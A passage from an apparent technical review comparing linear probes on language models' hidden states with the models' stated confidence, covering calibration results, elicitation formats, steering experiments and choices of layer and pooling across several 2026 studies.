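### Ahead on both scores

The same researchers also tested two open models from Zhipu AI, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without training them on forecasting. They trained probes on 11,835 graded answers, used a separate validation set to choose among layers and designs, and tested on 2,960 answers. They did not recalibrate the probes or the stated confidence. On both models, the probe did better than stated confidence on both AUROC and ECE. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's AUROC was 0.768 against 0.669 for stated confidence, and its ECE was 0.054 against 0.287. On GLM-4.5-Air, whose AUROC results were described earlier, the probe's ECE was 0.102 against 0.255.

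The ranking result is less secure than these figures suggest. The probes read the prompt and the model's written reasoning, cut off just before the final answer. GLM-4.7-Flash often drafted its answer while reasoning, so the probe could respond to an answer that was supposed to be hidden from it. GLM-4.5-Air sometimes wrote down a probability partway through, which gave the probe access to the very signal it was competing with. Sarfati and colleagues repeated the AUROC comparison without these answers:

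| Model | Answers kept | Probe's AUROC lead, all answers | Probe's AUROC lead, leaks removed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 423 | 0.099 | 0.055 | −0.006 to 0.111 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 1,747 | 0.092 | 0.110 | 0.069 to 0.149 |

The lead grew slightly for GLM-4.5-Air but fell by almost half for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the interval now includes zero. This drop doesn't show that the lead was an artefact, because only one answer in seven remained, which would have widened the interval in any case, and answers without a draft may differ from the rest in other ways. Sarfati and colleagues therefore claim only better calibration for GLM-4.7-Flash.

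Reading hidden states after the model has drafted an answer gives a probe no advantage over the model's stated confidence, because the model also states its confidence after answering. The draft matters more when the claim is that hidden states can be used to predict whether an answer will be right before the model has written it.

The most one-sided results come from Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They tested Qwen3-14B and Ministral 3 8B, two models that reason in writing before they answer, on 1,000 questions from each of four factual datasets, with ten answers per question. Their probe was a logistic regression on the hidden state between the end of the reasoning and the start of the answer. They trained it on 10,000 TriviaQA questions and applied it unchanged to the other three datasets. Two models, four datasets and three scores (AUROC,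 ECE and Brier) make 24 comparisons, and the probe won all of them. The results for Qwen3-14B, with the probe's figure first in each pair, were:

| Dataset | Share correct | AUROC | ECE | Brier score | Brier score of a constant forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.948 / 0.825 | 0.015 / 0.178 | 0.081 / 0.184 | 0.197 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.913 / 0.812 | 0.014 / 0.529 | 0.097 / 0.455 | 0.196 |
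| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.826 / 0.705 | 0.078 / 0.436 | 0.177 / 0.416 | 0.246 |
| SimpleQA | 6.6% | 0.704 / 0.627 | 0.075 / 0.661 | 0.076 / 0.532 | 0.061 |

Ministral's stated confidence ranked answers worse than Qwen's on every dataset, with AUROCs from 0.531 to 0.734. On TriviaQA, its ECE was 0.247, compared with 0.023 for the probe.

The probe beat stated confidence on both AUROC and ECE, but by very different margins. On EntityQuestions its ECE was 38 times lower, while its AUROC was 0.10 higher. The stated numbers ranked answers fairly well on that dataset but were far too high for a model that was right about a quarter of the time. Much of the probe's calibration lead came from the scale of the stated numbers, which recalibration can correct. When Xi and colleagues recalibrated Qwen's stated confidence on TriviaQA, its ECE fell to 0.013, level with the probe's, while its AUROC stayed at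 0.825. The probe's higher AUROC on that dataset is therefore better evidence that it used information missing from the stated number. Most of that information was about which questions the model could answer, since the probe was much worse at choosing among several answers to one question.

Qwen sometimes left out its confidence or wrote it in an unusable form, and on NQ-open only 72% of its answers came with a valid number. The main results score each signal on whatever answers it covered, so the two signals were not tested on exactly the same answers. Xi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with a fresh run of the same probe, using only questions where at least half of the ten answers had valid scores from every method. The ECE gaps hardly changed, but on SimpleQA the AUROC lead narrowed to 0.658 against 0.625. The 95% intervals extend several hundredths on either side of each figure,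 so that lead could be due to chance.

The labels are another possible source of bias, because another language model, Qwen3-32B, graded the answers and the probe was trained on its grades. If the grader made systematic mistakes, the probe could learn to predict them and score better as a result, while stated confidence could not. Xi and colleagues drew 500 of the TriviaQA answers and checked by hand every one that did not exactly match an accepted answer. They corrected two grades, which left the ECE of both signals unchanged. They note that this doesn't rule out shared errors on obscure or ambiguous questions.

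### A low ECE when few answers are right

The SimpleQA row shows that a low ECE can be misleading. SimpleQA contains short factual questions chosen to be difficult, and Qwen answered only 6.6% of them correctly. Its stated confidence was typically about 70%, giving an ECE of 0.661. The probe's ECE of 0.075 looks excellent by comparison.

A source that always gave a confidence of zero would have scored slightly better than the probe. Its ECE and Brier score would both equal the share of correct answers, 0.066, while the probe's were 0.075 and 0.076. When nearly all answers are wrong, any source that consistently gives low confidence gets a low ECE, whether or not its confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

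The probe's ECE was almost the same on NQ-open (0.078) as on SimpleQA, but on NQ-open its scores carried much more information about which answers were right. In the decomposition of the Brier score, its resolution was 0.077 out of a possible 0.246 on NQ-open and 0.004 out of a possible 0.061 on SimpleQA. Its AUROC was 0.826 on NQ-open and 0.704 on SimpleQA. Perfect recalibration would have removed the reliability term of 0.019 on SimpleQA, but the Brier score would still have been about 0.057, only slightly better than the constant forecast.

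Ministral's results on SimpleQA were worse. Its stated confidence ranked answers barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.531, and its probe reached 0.628. Xi and colleagues' decomposition for Ministral used a slightly different choice of probe, which had a resolution of 0.001 on SimpleQA and a Brier score of 0.116, about twice that of a constant forecast. The probe still beat stated confidence, which had a Brier score of 0.671, but a comparison between the two can't show whether either is useful, and both did worse than the constant forecast.

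The probe clearly beat the constant forecast on every dataset except SimpleQA. Qwen's stated confidence beat the constant forecast only on TriviaQA, scoring 0.184 against about 0.19, and did much worse than it on the other three datasets.

### Behind other signals

In two studies, probes did worse than another signal, though not worse than stated confidence. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, turned SimpleQA into a four-option multiple-choice test. Gemma 3 27B chose an option. In a separate step, the researchers showed it the question and its choice and asked it to pick one of ten confidence levels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They also recorded the probability the model gave to its chosen option and calibrated it by temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw output scores by a constant.

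Probes on the hidden state just before the answer reached an AUROC of 0.59 at the best layer, while the corrected token probability reached about 0.62, or 0.63 in the supplementary results. Kumaran and colleagues call the two results comparable. The difference is small given the standard error, which by Hanley and McNeil's method is about 0.02 for an AUROC near 0.6 on 1,000 questions, if right and wrong answers are roughly balanced. The probe still ranked answers better than the model's stated confidence, which had an AUROC of 0.533. In the earlier experiments by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, stated confidence from the same model had reached 0.71, which shows how much these figures depend on the task.

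Despite the low score, the hidden state held a good deal of information about how sure the model would appear. Linear probes at the same position explained 39% of the variation in stated confidence and 58% of the variation in token probability. But on these questions, how sure the model appeared had little to do with whether it was right.

Recalibration shows again how ECE alone can point to the wrong signal. Kumaran and colleagues measured stated confidence and token probability in four models:

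| Model | AUROC: stated / token | Raw ECE: stated | Recalibrated ECE: stated / token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.533 / 0.631 | 0.241 | 0.018 / 0.033 |
| GPT-4o | 0.546 / 0.746 | 0.266 | 0.001 / 0.037 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.559 / 0.681 | 0.159 | 0.032 / 0.107 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.604 / 0.703 | 0.187 | 0.005 / 0.079 |

After recalibration, stated confidence had a lower ECE and a lower AUROC than the probes in all four models. Grimbly's tests had a similar result, with a low ECE after recalibration and an AUROC near chance. However, the researchers here recalibrated stated confidence with isotonic regression, which is more flexible than the temperature scaling used for the probes.

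Stated confidence sometimes did better than token probability. In Xi and colleagues' test on TriviaQA, Qwen's stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.825, compared with 0.636 for its token probability. This is probably because Qwen had already reached an answer in its written reasoning, so it gave the answer's words a high probability whether they were right or wrong.

Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Without Naming*, used a different task, in which the model reads a definition and has to produce the word. Qwen2.5-72B, for example, answered "isolationism" 21 times in a row when the right word was "unilateralism". The dataset has 1,503 English and 903 Chinese words. The researchers compared several ways to predict whether a model would fail to name the word, using two Qwen2.5 and two Llama 3.1 models in both languages, which makes eight combinations. The AUROCs were:

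| Signal | Lowest to highest AUROC | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| P(True) | 0.72–0.84 | An answer, then a second pass to judge it |
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.73–0.81 | Twenty sampled answers |
| Probe on hidden states | 0.58–0.72 | One pass, no answer |
| Probability of "Yes" when asked if it would recognise the word | 0.52–0.70 | One pass, no answer |
| Written rating from 0 to 100 | 0.50–0.59 | A written reply, before any attempt |

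Entropy measures how spread out the sampled answers are, so it uses much the same information as sampling agreement. Entropy and P(True) both beat the probe, but they used answers the model had already produced, while the probe used only information from the definition. The result shows that a model's outputs can be more informative than one of its hidden states, but it doesn't compare the two at the same point in the process.

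A mismatch between the question and the scoring explains the written rating's poor result more simply than a failure to report does. Before the model tried to name a word, Xia and colleagues asked how confident it was that it could pick the word out of four options. They then scored the rating on whether the model could produce the word unaided. Of the English words that a model persistently failed to name, it clearly recognised about 11 for every one it clearly did not. A high rating could therefore be an accurate answer to the question and still count as an error. Because the rating doesn't measure confidence in an answer, it is weak evidence about stated confidence in general.

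Some of the loss seems to come from the written format. When the researchers asked the same question in yes-or-no form and read the probability of "Yes", known as P(True), AUROC rose as high as 0.70. Even with instructions to use the full range and avoid round numbers, the written ratings took only 3 to 19 distinct values, compared with at least 440 for P(True). The study reports no ECE, so it can't show whether any of these signals is calibrated.

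### The results side by side

Stated confidence did not rank answers clearly better than a probe trained on correctness in any of these studies, though the two tied on forecasts. The size of the probe's lead varies widely, but these comparisons can't separate the effects of training data, timing and difficulty. The probes with the highest AUROCs were trained on about 4,000 to 50,000 questions, and most used hidden states from after the model had reasoned in writing. Kumaran and colleagues and Xia and colleagues trained their probes on about 2,000 examples or fewer, with no written reasoning. Their questions also differed from those in the other studies, and SimpleQA was hard for Xi and colleagues' probe too. Timing is unlikely to explain everything, because a probe on the forecasting model already reached an AUROC of about 0.76 at the end of the prompt.

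In the table below, the first figure in each pair is for the probe and the second is for stated confidence. ECEs are for raw scores unless otherwise noted, and a dash means the study doesn't include that figure.

| Study and test | Answers | AUROC | ECE | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, news forecasts | 3,020 | 0.756 / 0.758 | 0.044 / 0.093 | – |
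| Sarfati and colleagues, GLM-4.7-Flash, news forecasts | 2,960 | 0.768 / 0.669 | 0.054 / 0.287 | AUROC lead not significant without leaked answers |
| Sarfati and colleagues, GLM-4.5-Air, news forecasts | 2,960 | 0.783 / 0.691 | 0.102 / 0.255 | AUROC lead remains without leaked probabilities |
| Sarfati and colleagues, trained Qwen3-8B, competition mathematics | 580 | 0.929 / at most 0.865 | 0.143 / 0.125 (stated confidence recalibrated) | Token probability: AUROC 0.865 |
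| Ghosh and colleagues, Qwen2.5 family, facts and mathematics | 842 | – | 0.034 / 0.033 (both recalibrated) | Resolution 0.052 / 0.032; sampling agreement 0.064 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, TriviaQA | About 10,000 | 0.948 / 0.825 | 0.015 / 0.178 | Token probability: AUROC 0.636 |
| Xi and colleagues, Qwen3-14B, SimpleQA | About 10,000 | 0.704 / 0.627 | 0.075 / 0.661 | Both have a worse Brier score than a constant forecast |
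| Kumaran and colleagues, Gemma 3 27B, multiple-choice SimpleQA | 1,000 (about 2,000 for the probe) | 0.59 / 0.533 | – / 0.241 | Token probability: AUROC 0.62–0.63 |
| Xia and colleagues, four models, naming words | 1,503 English or 903 Chinese words per model | 0.58–0.72 / 0.50–0.59 | – | P(True): AUROC 0.72–0.84 |

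## How stated confidence is elicited and what it responds to

The head-to-head studies variously asked for confidence as a number from 0 to 100 or as one of ten phrases, before or after the answer. Several experiments suggest that the wording matters a good deal, so these replies may not all measure the same thing.

### Asking the same model in three formats

Ghosh and colleagues asked five Qwen2.5 models 500 questions from each of six datasets and elicited their confidence in three formats: a whole number from 0 to 100, one of five labels from "CERTAIN" to "NO_IDEA", and a choice between answering and passing. In the last format, a right answer earned 1 point, a wrong answer lost 2 and a pass scored 0.

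The minimum rank correlation for treating two formats as one measure was set at 0.60 before the test. A correlation of 1 means that two formats rank the questions in the same order, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The correlation was 0.126 between the number and the labels, 0.247 between the labels and the answer-or-pass choice, and −0.069 between the number and the answer-or-pass choice.

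With these points, answering gains points on average only if the chance of being right is above 2/3, so a model that states a confidence of 90 should always answer. The models stated 90 or higher in 13,121 of 15,000 replies, yet they declined to answer 26.8% of those questions.

Part of the problem is that numbers bunched at the top of the scale can't correlate strongly with anything. The labels had a similar problem in the one model without instruction tuning, which used almost only "CERTAIN" and "NO_IDEA". All five models also come from one family and are small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

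Stated confidence was more stable in other tests. In *I-CALM* (2026), a study of when models should decline to answer, GPT-4o mini had similar Brier scores and ECEs under four paraphrases of the prompt on PopQA, a set of factual questions. Changing the format of the number also made little difference. But these scores are averages over a dataset, and they can stay the same even when the ranking of individual questions by confidence changes. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia and colleagues changed the scale, the key word ("probability", "certainty" or "confidence") and whether the model gave its confidence as a number or a phrase. Stated confidence scored 0.913 for robustness to these changes, compared with 0.986 when only the wording of the request for an answer changed.

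### A few favourite numbers

Newer and larger models also use little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school mathematics and questions that invite common misconceptions. They asked for a whole number from 0 to 100:

| Model | Most common number (share of replies) | Distinct numbers used | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 (42.1%) | 21 | 0.88 | 0.08 |
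| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 (35.6%) | 28 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 (51.2%) | 19 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| LLaMA-4-Scout | 90 (38.9%) | 24 | 0.80 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 (68.4%) | 17 | 0.79 | 0.15 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100 (55.8%) | 15 | 0.74 | 0.17 |

In every model, the three most common numbers made up at least 78% of replies. The most common number was also too high. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 79% of the time when it stated 100, and GPT-5.2 was right 85% of the time when it stated 95. Even so, the AUROCs range from 0.74 to 0.88. Coarse numbers can evidently rank answers fairly well, so coarseness alone doesn't explain the near-chance results in some head-to-head tests.

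When Dai and Wang then raised the lower end of the scale to 60, the models' ratings still clustered near the top instead of spreading out over the new range. The models also kept favoring round numbers, even on unusual scales such as 0 to 73. For every model, a 0–20 scale scored higher than a 0–100 scale on a ratio that compares how well the ratings separate right from wrong answers with how well the model does the task. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 0.95 for GPT-5.2 and from 0.82 to 0.89 for LLaMA-4-Maverick. But it counts ratings above 0.9 or 0.95 as high confidence. A 0–20 scale has one value above 0.95 and a 0–100 scale has five, so some of the gain may come from where the cut-off falls.

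### The probabilities behind the written number

When a model writes "95", it has first assigned a probability to every possible digit. Merdjanovska and colleagues used these probabilities to compute an average over the numbers the model might have written:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d), with d running from 0 to 9

Suppose the model wrote 95. For the tens digit, it gave 9 a probability of 0.8 and 8 a probability of 0.2. For the units digit, it gave 5 a probability of 0.7 and 0 a probability of 0.3. The tens contribute 88 and the units 3.5, so the confidence is 91.5 instead of 95. The formula is an approximation because it treats the two digits as independent, although the probabilities for the units digit apply only after the tens digit that the model wrote.

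The averaged numbers take hundreds of values, but for Qwen3-32B they barely raised AUROC and only lowered ECE from 0.235 to 0.234. The main benefit was a wider choice of cut-offs. On the film reviews, a user who wanted 98% accuracy had to set aside 28.1% of the answers with the averaged numbers, compared with 39.7% with the printed ones. For this model, the digit probabilities therefore added little information about correctness beyond the printed number.

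Label probabilities can also seem better at identifying errors than they are. *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction* (2026) covers models that sort images of bowel tissue into nine classes. One model, MedGemma, stated the same confidence in 96% of its replies. On the 937 images with recorded probabilities for all nine class labels, those probabilities were worse than random ordering at identifying errors. Their apparent advantage over stated confidence came from images where at least one label was missing from the record, which contained only the 20 most likely tokens.

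### Hedging words

A model can also express doubt in words such as "probably" or "might" instead of a number. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025) compared three measures of confidence across 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test. Each model reasoned briefly, answered and stated its confidence as a number, which was the first measure. For the second, another model, LLaMA-4-Maverick, rated how uncertain the response sounded. The third was the average token probability of the response.

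Averaged over the 80 models, the hedging score did best, with AUROC and ECE both roughly 10% better than the next-best measure. This suggests that a model's text can contain a better sign of doubt even when its stated number is poor. But the comparison somewhat favors the hedging score, because the judge tended to rate replies that ignored the instructions as uncertain. Many of those replies were wrong, so small models could get a good AUROC by failing to follow the format. Tao and colleagues checked the judge only in a small experiment.

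They also found that the correlation between ECE and AUROC across models was generally low, and close to zero for the hedging score. A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that a model is less confident in its wrong answers than in its correct ones.

### How the comparison score depends on the prompt

Token probability, which many studies compare with stated confidence, also depends on the prompt. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) measured each answer's token probability while changing only the text before it, keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label fixed. They tested five open models on four datasets, for a total of 20 settings.

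One version put the bare question and "Answer:" before the answer. Another used the prompt that had produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The averages over the 20 settings were:

| Score | Text before the answer | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Request for a guess and its probability | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability | Bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
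| Token probability | Request for a guess and its probability | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average ECE of token probability is almost the same in the two rows, but individual settings changed a lot. The difference in ECE between stated confidence and token probability moved by 0.287 on average, rising in some settings and falling in others. In 8 of the 20 settings, the two scores switched places as the better calibrated, and the 95% intervals excluded a tie both before and after.

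The answers' average token probability explains the reversals. It was 0.149 after the bare question, which is closer to the accuracy of a model that is usually wrong, and 0.732 after the longer prompt, which is closer to that of a model that is usually right. Token probability was better calibrated after the longer prompt in eight of the ten settings with accuracy above 0.5 and in none of those with accuracy below 0.5.

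The longer prompt raised token probability's AUROC in all 20 settings, moving it on average from well behind stated confidence to slightly ahead. A change of scale can't explain this, because AUROC depends only on how the answers are ranked. Most of the change came from the instruction. A prompt that asked only for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, brought the two scores nearly level. Kim and Kang found smaller shifts in most models when the answer was a letter from a list of options, and they didn't test models that reason before answering.

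A paper that reports stated confidence as better or worse than token probability needs to give the full prompt used to get each score. For judging a model's own answers, the natural prompt to use is the one that produced them.

### Whose answer it is, and how it is spelled

Researchers can also vary the answer being rated. Kim and Kang wrote different answers into the model's reply and let the model add only the probability. On TriviaQA, they compared two accepted forms of the same correct answer. Models gave the dataset's main form 0.114 more confidence than the first alias listed, probably because the main form was closer to how they would have written the answer.

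This is twice the effect of being right. On average, the models gave a correct answer only 0.056 more confidence than a plausible wrong answer taken from another model, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. They could still reject absurd answers, giving an average confidence of 0.183 to answers that belonged to other questions. When a model had answered wrongly, it was about as confident in its own answer as in the correct one.

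In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) showed six open models multiple-choice questions with an answer, changing only whether the answer appeared in the model's turn of the conversation or the user's. Average confidence was higher when the answer was in the model's turn, by 0.158 when measured with P(True), 0.181 when the models gave a percentage, and 0.268 when they chose a phrase from "very low" to "very high". The effect varied widely between models. For percentages, it was 0.015 in the largest Llama model and 0.354 in the larger Qwen3 model.

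The answer is identical in both cases, so its chance of being right can't explain the difference. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for confidence, which lowered ECE in their test. But they asked about all four options to each question, so three quarters of the rated answers were wrong, and almost anything that lowers confidence would lower ECE here. The lower ECE doesn't show that the models became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

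In Kim and Kang's experiment, the models slightly favoured their own wrong answers even though nobody told them whose answers they were. Part of the preference may therefore come from agreeing with the answer rather than from the answer being their own.

### Changing hidden states to change the number

These experiments change the prompt, while others intervene inside the model, often by steering. To steer a model, researchers take the average difference between hidden states from two groups of cases, such as high- and low-confidence replies, and add a multiple of it to the hidden state as the model runs. If the reply shifts as expected, the output depends on that part of the hidden state.

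As described at the start, Kumaran and colleagues used steering to argue that Gemma 3 27B forms its confidence just after the answer and retrieves it later. Because steering can disturb a model in unintended ways, they also replaced the hidden state at the line break after a high-confidence answer with one from a low-confidence answer to another question, leaving the text unchanged. Stated confidence fell, and the opposite swap raised it. Swaps between answers with similar confidence had no such effect, so importing another question's content doesn't by itself explain the result.

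In another test, they blanked out the answer, and stated confidence fell to its lowest level. Restoring only the hidden state at the line break recovered part of the lost confidence. They found that the position after the answer played the same role in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering.

The stored estimate reflects more than the answer's token probability. Six measures based on token probability together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the hidden state at the line break explained 38%. Altering the hidden state that produced the first word of the answer had no effect on stated confidence. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well the answer fits the question. Their experiments locate this evaluation but don't establish whether it is an estimate of correctness.

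### Confidence as readiness to commit

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a model first answers a question and then, in a separate step, rates how likely its answer is to be correct. Later it receives the answer again and decides whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The rating comes before any mention of this decision. The same rating can then be scored on whether it separates right answers from wrong ones and on whether it separates answers the model keeps from those it withholds.

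Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating format, the AUROC of stated confidence was on average 0.16 higher for the decision than for correctness. For token probability, the average difference was close to zero. The gap for stated confidence also appeared in 15 of 16 tests of models that reason before answering. Kumaran and colleagues had found something similar in their multiple-choice study, where stated confidence helped predict which questions four models would decline, beyond what token probability could predict, even after recalibration.

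If a model withholds answers whenever its confidence is low, its confidence will predict that decision better than it predicts correctness, even if that confidence is an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probability could account for. In the four models that didn't reason first, the remainder predicted the decision with a median AUROC of 0.64 and correctness with a median of 0.49, which is about chance. Kumaran reads this as evidence of a separate commitment component, arguing that if stated confidence were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder would be noise and predict neither.

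This holds only if the noise enters as the model writes the number. If the model bases both the number and the later decision on the same faulty estimate, errors in that estimate will predict the decision but not correctness, which is the pattern Kumaran found. The test shows that something unrelated to correctness affects both the number and the decision, but not whether it is a readiness to commit or an error in judging the answer.

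Probes on Gemma 4 31B give more direct evidence. Kumaran trained one probe to predict correctness and another to predict the later decision, both from the hidden state right after the answer. The decision probe reached an AUROC of 0.94 and the correctness probe about 0.66. At the end of the question, before the model had answered, the decision probe reached only 0.68 and the correctness probe 0.53. The decision was thus largely predictable once the model had answered, even before it was asked to decide, but much less predictable before it answered.

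The correctness probe scored 0.66, closely matching the best prediction from combining two forms of stated confidence with token probability. On these questions, the probe therefore provided little information about correctness that wasn't already available from the model's outputs. The decision probe, however, scored about 0.12 higher than the same combination.

Kumaran then steered Gemma 4 along the direction for stated confidence, after removing what it shared with the direction for token probability. Pushing towards low confidence made the model withhold more answers, while pushing towards high confidence had a smaller effect, possibly because the model withheld few answers to begin with. The test used 200 questions and one model. In Gemma 3, the two directions were too similar to separate.

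### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) compare internal signals for accuracy and stated confidence in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They had each model attempt each question 50 times and trained a linear probe to predict the share of correct answers. A second probe predicted the confidence the model stated when asked to rate its chances without solving the problem. On new questions in Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe explained 55% of the variation in accuracy, and the second explained 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

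Miao and Ungar then compared the two probes' weights using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the weights point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that overconfidence is "a readout failure, not a knowledge deficit", meaning that the model contains a good estimate of its accuracy but its stated number comes from elsewhere.

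A cosine near zero between the two probes' directions is weaker evidence of separate signals than it looks, because two random lists of several thousand numbers are almost always nearly at right angles. The probes' predictions can also be related despite a cosine near zero, because different entries of the hidden state can rise and fall together. When Miao and Ungar defined the directions by average differences between groups instead of by trained weights, the cosine rose to 0.26 at one layer, so the two signals partly agreed.

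When the prompt asked the model to both rate its confidence and solve the problem, that cosine fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they took the hidden states from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal therefore seems to come from the instructions.

Steering showed that the confidence direction affects stated confidence. On mathematics problems, it moved Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the strength and sign of the steering. Miao and Ungar then used the accuracy probe to set a target for each question and steered stated confidence towards it. This reduced ECE from 35.1% to 3.3% in Mistral-7B and from 14.9% to 3.7% in Llama. The result doesn't show that the models would have reported the probe's estimates without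 steering, because the probe had learned them from graded answers.

### A poor report or a report of something else

Miao and Ungar treat stated confidence as a failed report of correctness, while Kumaran treats it mainly as a sign of whether the model will stand by its answer. The prompts support the first reading, since the model is asked how likely its answer is to be right. Dai and Wang's AUROCs of up to 0.88 also show that stated confidence can contain a good deal of information about correctness. Kumaran accepts this and claims only that the model's commitment to its answer has the stronger influence.

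The second reading better explains why confidence rises when an answer appears in the model's own turn, and why a model can be as sure of its own error as of the right answer. Neither condition makes an answer more likely to be true, but both could plausibly make a model readier to stand by it. The probe results on Gemma 4 also point this way, since they showed little knowledge of correctness that the model left unreported. A biased estimate of correctness could still produce all of these effects, and no experiment here rules that out.

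The dispute matters little to someone who relies on a model's stated confidence, because it should be judged against correctness however the model produced it. The dispute matters more for the claim that models know more than they say. A probe trained on correctness labels learns to predict whether an answer is correct, while a model that hasn't been trained to state its confidence may be reporting something else. The model's lower AUROC would then be partly due to this difference, not to a failure to report what it knows. Training the model to state better confidence numbers could reduce the difference.

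## Choosing the layer, the token and the form of the probe

A model has dozens of layers, each with a hidden state at every token, and researchers can turn those states into a score in several ways. They usually try many combinations of layer, token and scoring method and report one that did well, but they usually try only one prompt for stated confidence.

Sarfati and colleagues trained probes on the forecasting model Eternis-Forecaster 8B in 756 combinations of 36 layers, three ways of combining tokens and seven reading positions. For Qwen3-14B, Xi and colleagues searched 880 combinations at each of two sampling temperatures, covering all 40 layers, two kinds of internal vector and eleven strengths of regularisation, a penalty that keeps a probe's weights small so that it fits less noise. Both teams took each model's stated confidence from one prompt.

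Some search is unavoidable, because nobody knows in advance where a model holds information about its own errors. But searching gives the probe many more chances to do well.

### The layer

In the forecasting model, probes ranked forecasts best at layers 19 to 24, a little past the middle. Xi and colleagues found a broad plateau in probe performance at roughly 60 to 65% of the model's depth, and their probes did worse on unfamiliar datasets at layers closer to the output. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, studied long mathematical solutions and found that performance peaked at layer 23 of 36 in both of their models.

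Other studies found peaks at different layers. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, predicted whether a model's code would pass its tests and found a peak at layer 30 of 36. That study covered only layers 29 to 36, so an earlier layer may work better. Aiersilan (2026), in *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs*, found earlier peaks in two models and later ones in a third. Those models read true and false answers from the datasets instead of writing their own.

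| Study | Model | Best layers | Share of depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfati and colleagues | Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 19–24 of 36 | 53–67% |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 21–27 of 40 | 53–68% |
| Xi and colleagues | Ministral 3 8B | 20–24 of 34 | 59–71% |
| Subhnil and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 23 of 36 | 64% |
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 30 of 36 | 83% |
| Aiersilan | Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B | 13–18 of 32 | 41–56% |
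| Aiersilan | Qwen2.5-7B | 19–25 of 28 | 68–89% |

Within these ranges the exact layer often matters little. For Qwen3-4B, the AUROC at layer 23 was 0.726, and its 95% interval (0.708 to 0.745) overlaps those of most neighbouring layers. The eight layers in Di Cicco's study had cross-validated AUROCs between 0.873 and 0.878. Aiersilan estimates that using one fixed layer per model would lower the AUROC by at most 0.02 compared with using the best layer for each dataset.

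The choice of layer made a larger difference for Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Layer Selection for Hallucination Detection*. They trained a small neural network at every layer of two models and compared seven rules for choosing among the layers. Averaged over five question-answering datasets, the chosen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.603 to 0.725 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.739 to 0.853 for Mistral 7B, depending on the rule. With the worst rule, the Llama probe scored lower than a simple measure of word overlap (0.620), which could have led someone to conclude that probing doesn't work on this model.

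The paper's own rule, which needs no correctness labels, was the best on average. It uses the first lasting peak in intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many independent numbers are needed to describe the hidden states at a layer. On question answering, it tied with choosing the layer with the lowest validation loss on Llama (0.725 for both) and was slightly ahead on Mistral (0.853 against 0.846). Its lead was larger on summaries, at 0.771 against 0.712 on Mistral.

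The best layer can also depend on the measure used to choose it. Subhnil and colleagues chose layer 23 by AUROC, but a measure of the usable information in each layer peaked at layer 28 in the smaller model and layer 18 in the larger one.

### Pooling and the probe's scale

The forecasting study tried three ways of pooling the hidden states of many tokens into one input for the probe. Mean pooling averages them. Attention pooling takes a weighted average, with weights that the probe learns, so that a few tokens can dominate. Covariance pooling computes

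pooled matrix = (1 / N) × (XL)ᵀ(XR)

Here X has one row for each of the N tokens, and L and R are learned matrices that each reduce a hidden state to 64 numbers. Each entry of the result is the average over tokens of the product of one number from XL and one from XR. The result therefore captures which features tend to be strong at the same tokens, which a plain average can't do. The probe's score is a weighted sum of the 4,096 entries plus a constant.

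Attention and covariance probes ranked forecasts about equally well, but attention probes were persistently overconfident and covariance probes were much better calibrated. Sarfati and colleagues therefore used a covariance probe at layer 21, read at the end of the reasoning. They compared this probe with stated confidence, so part of its lead in calibration came from the choice of pooling.

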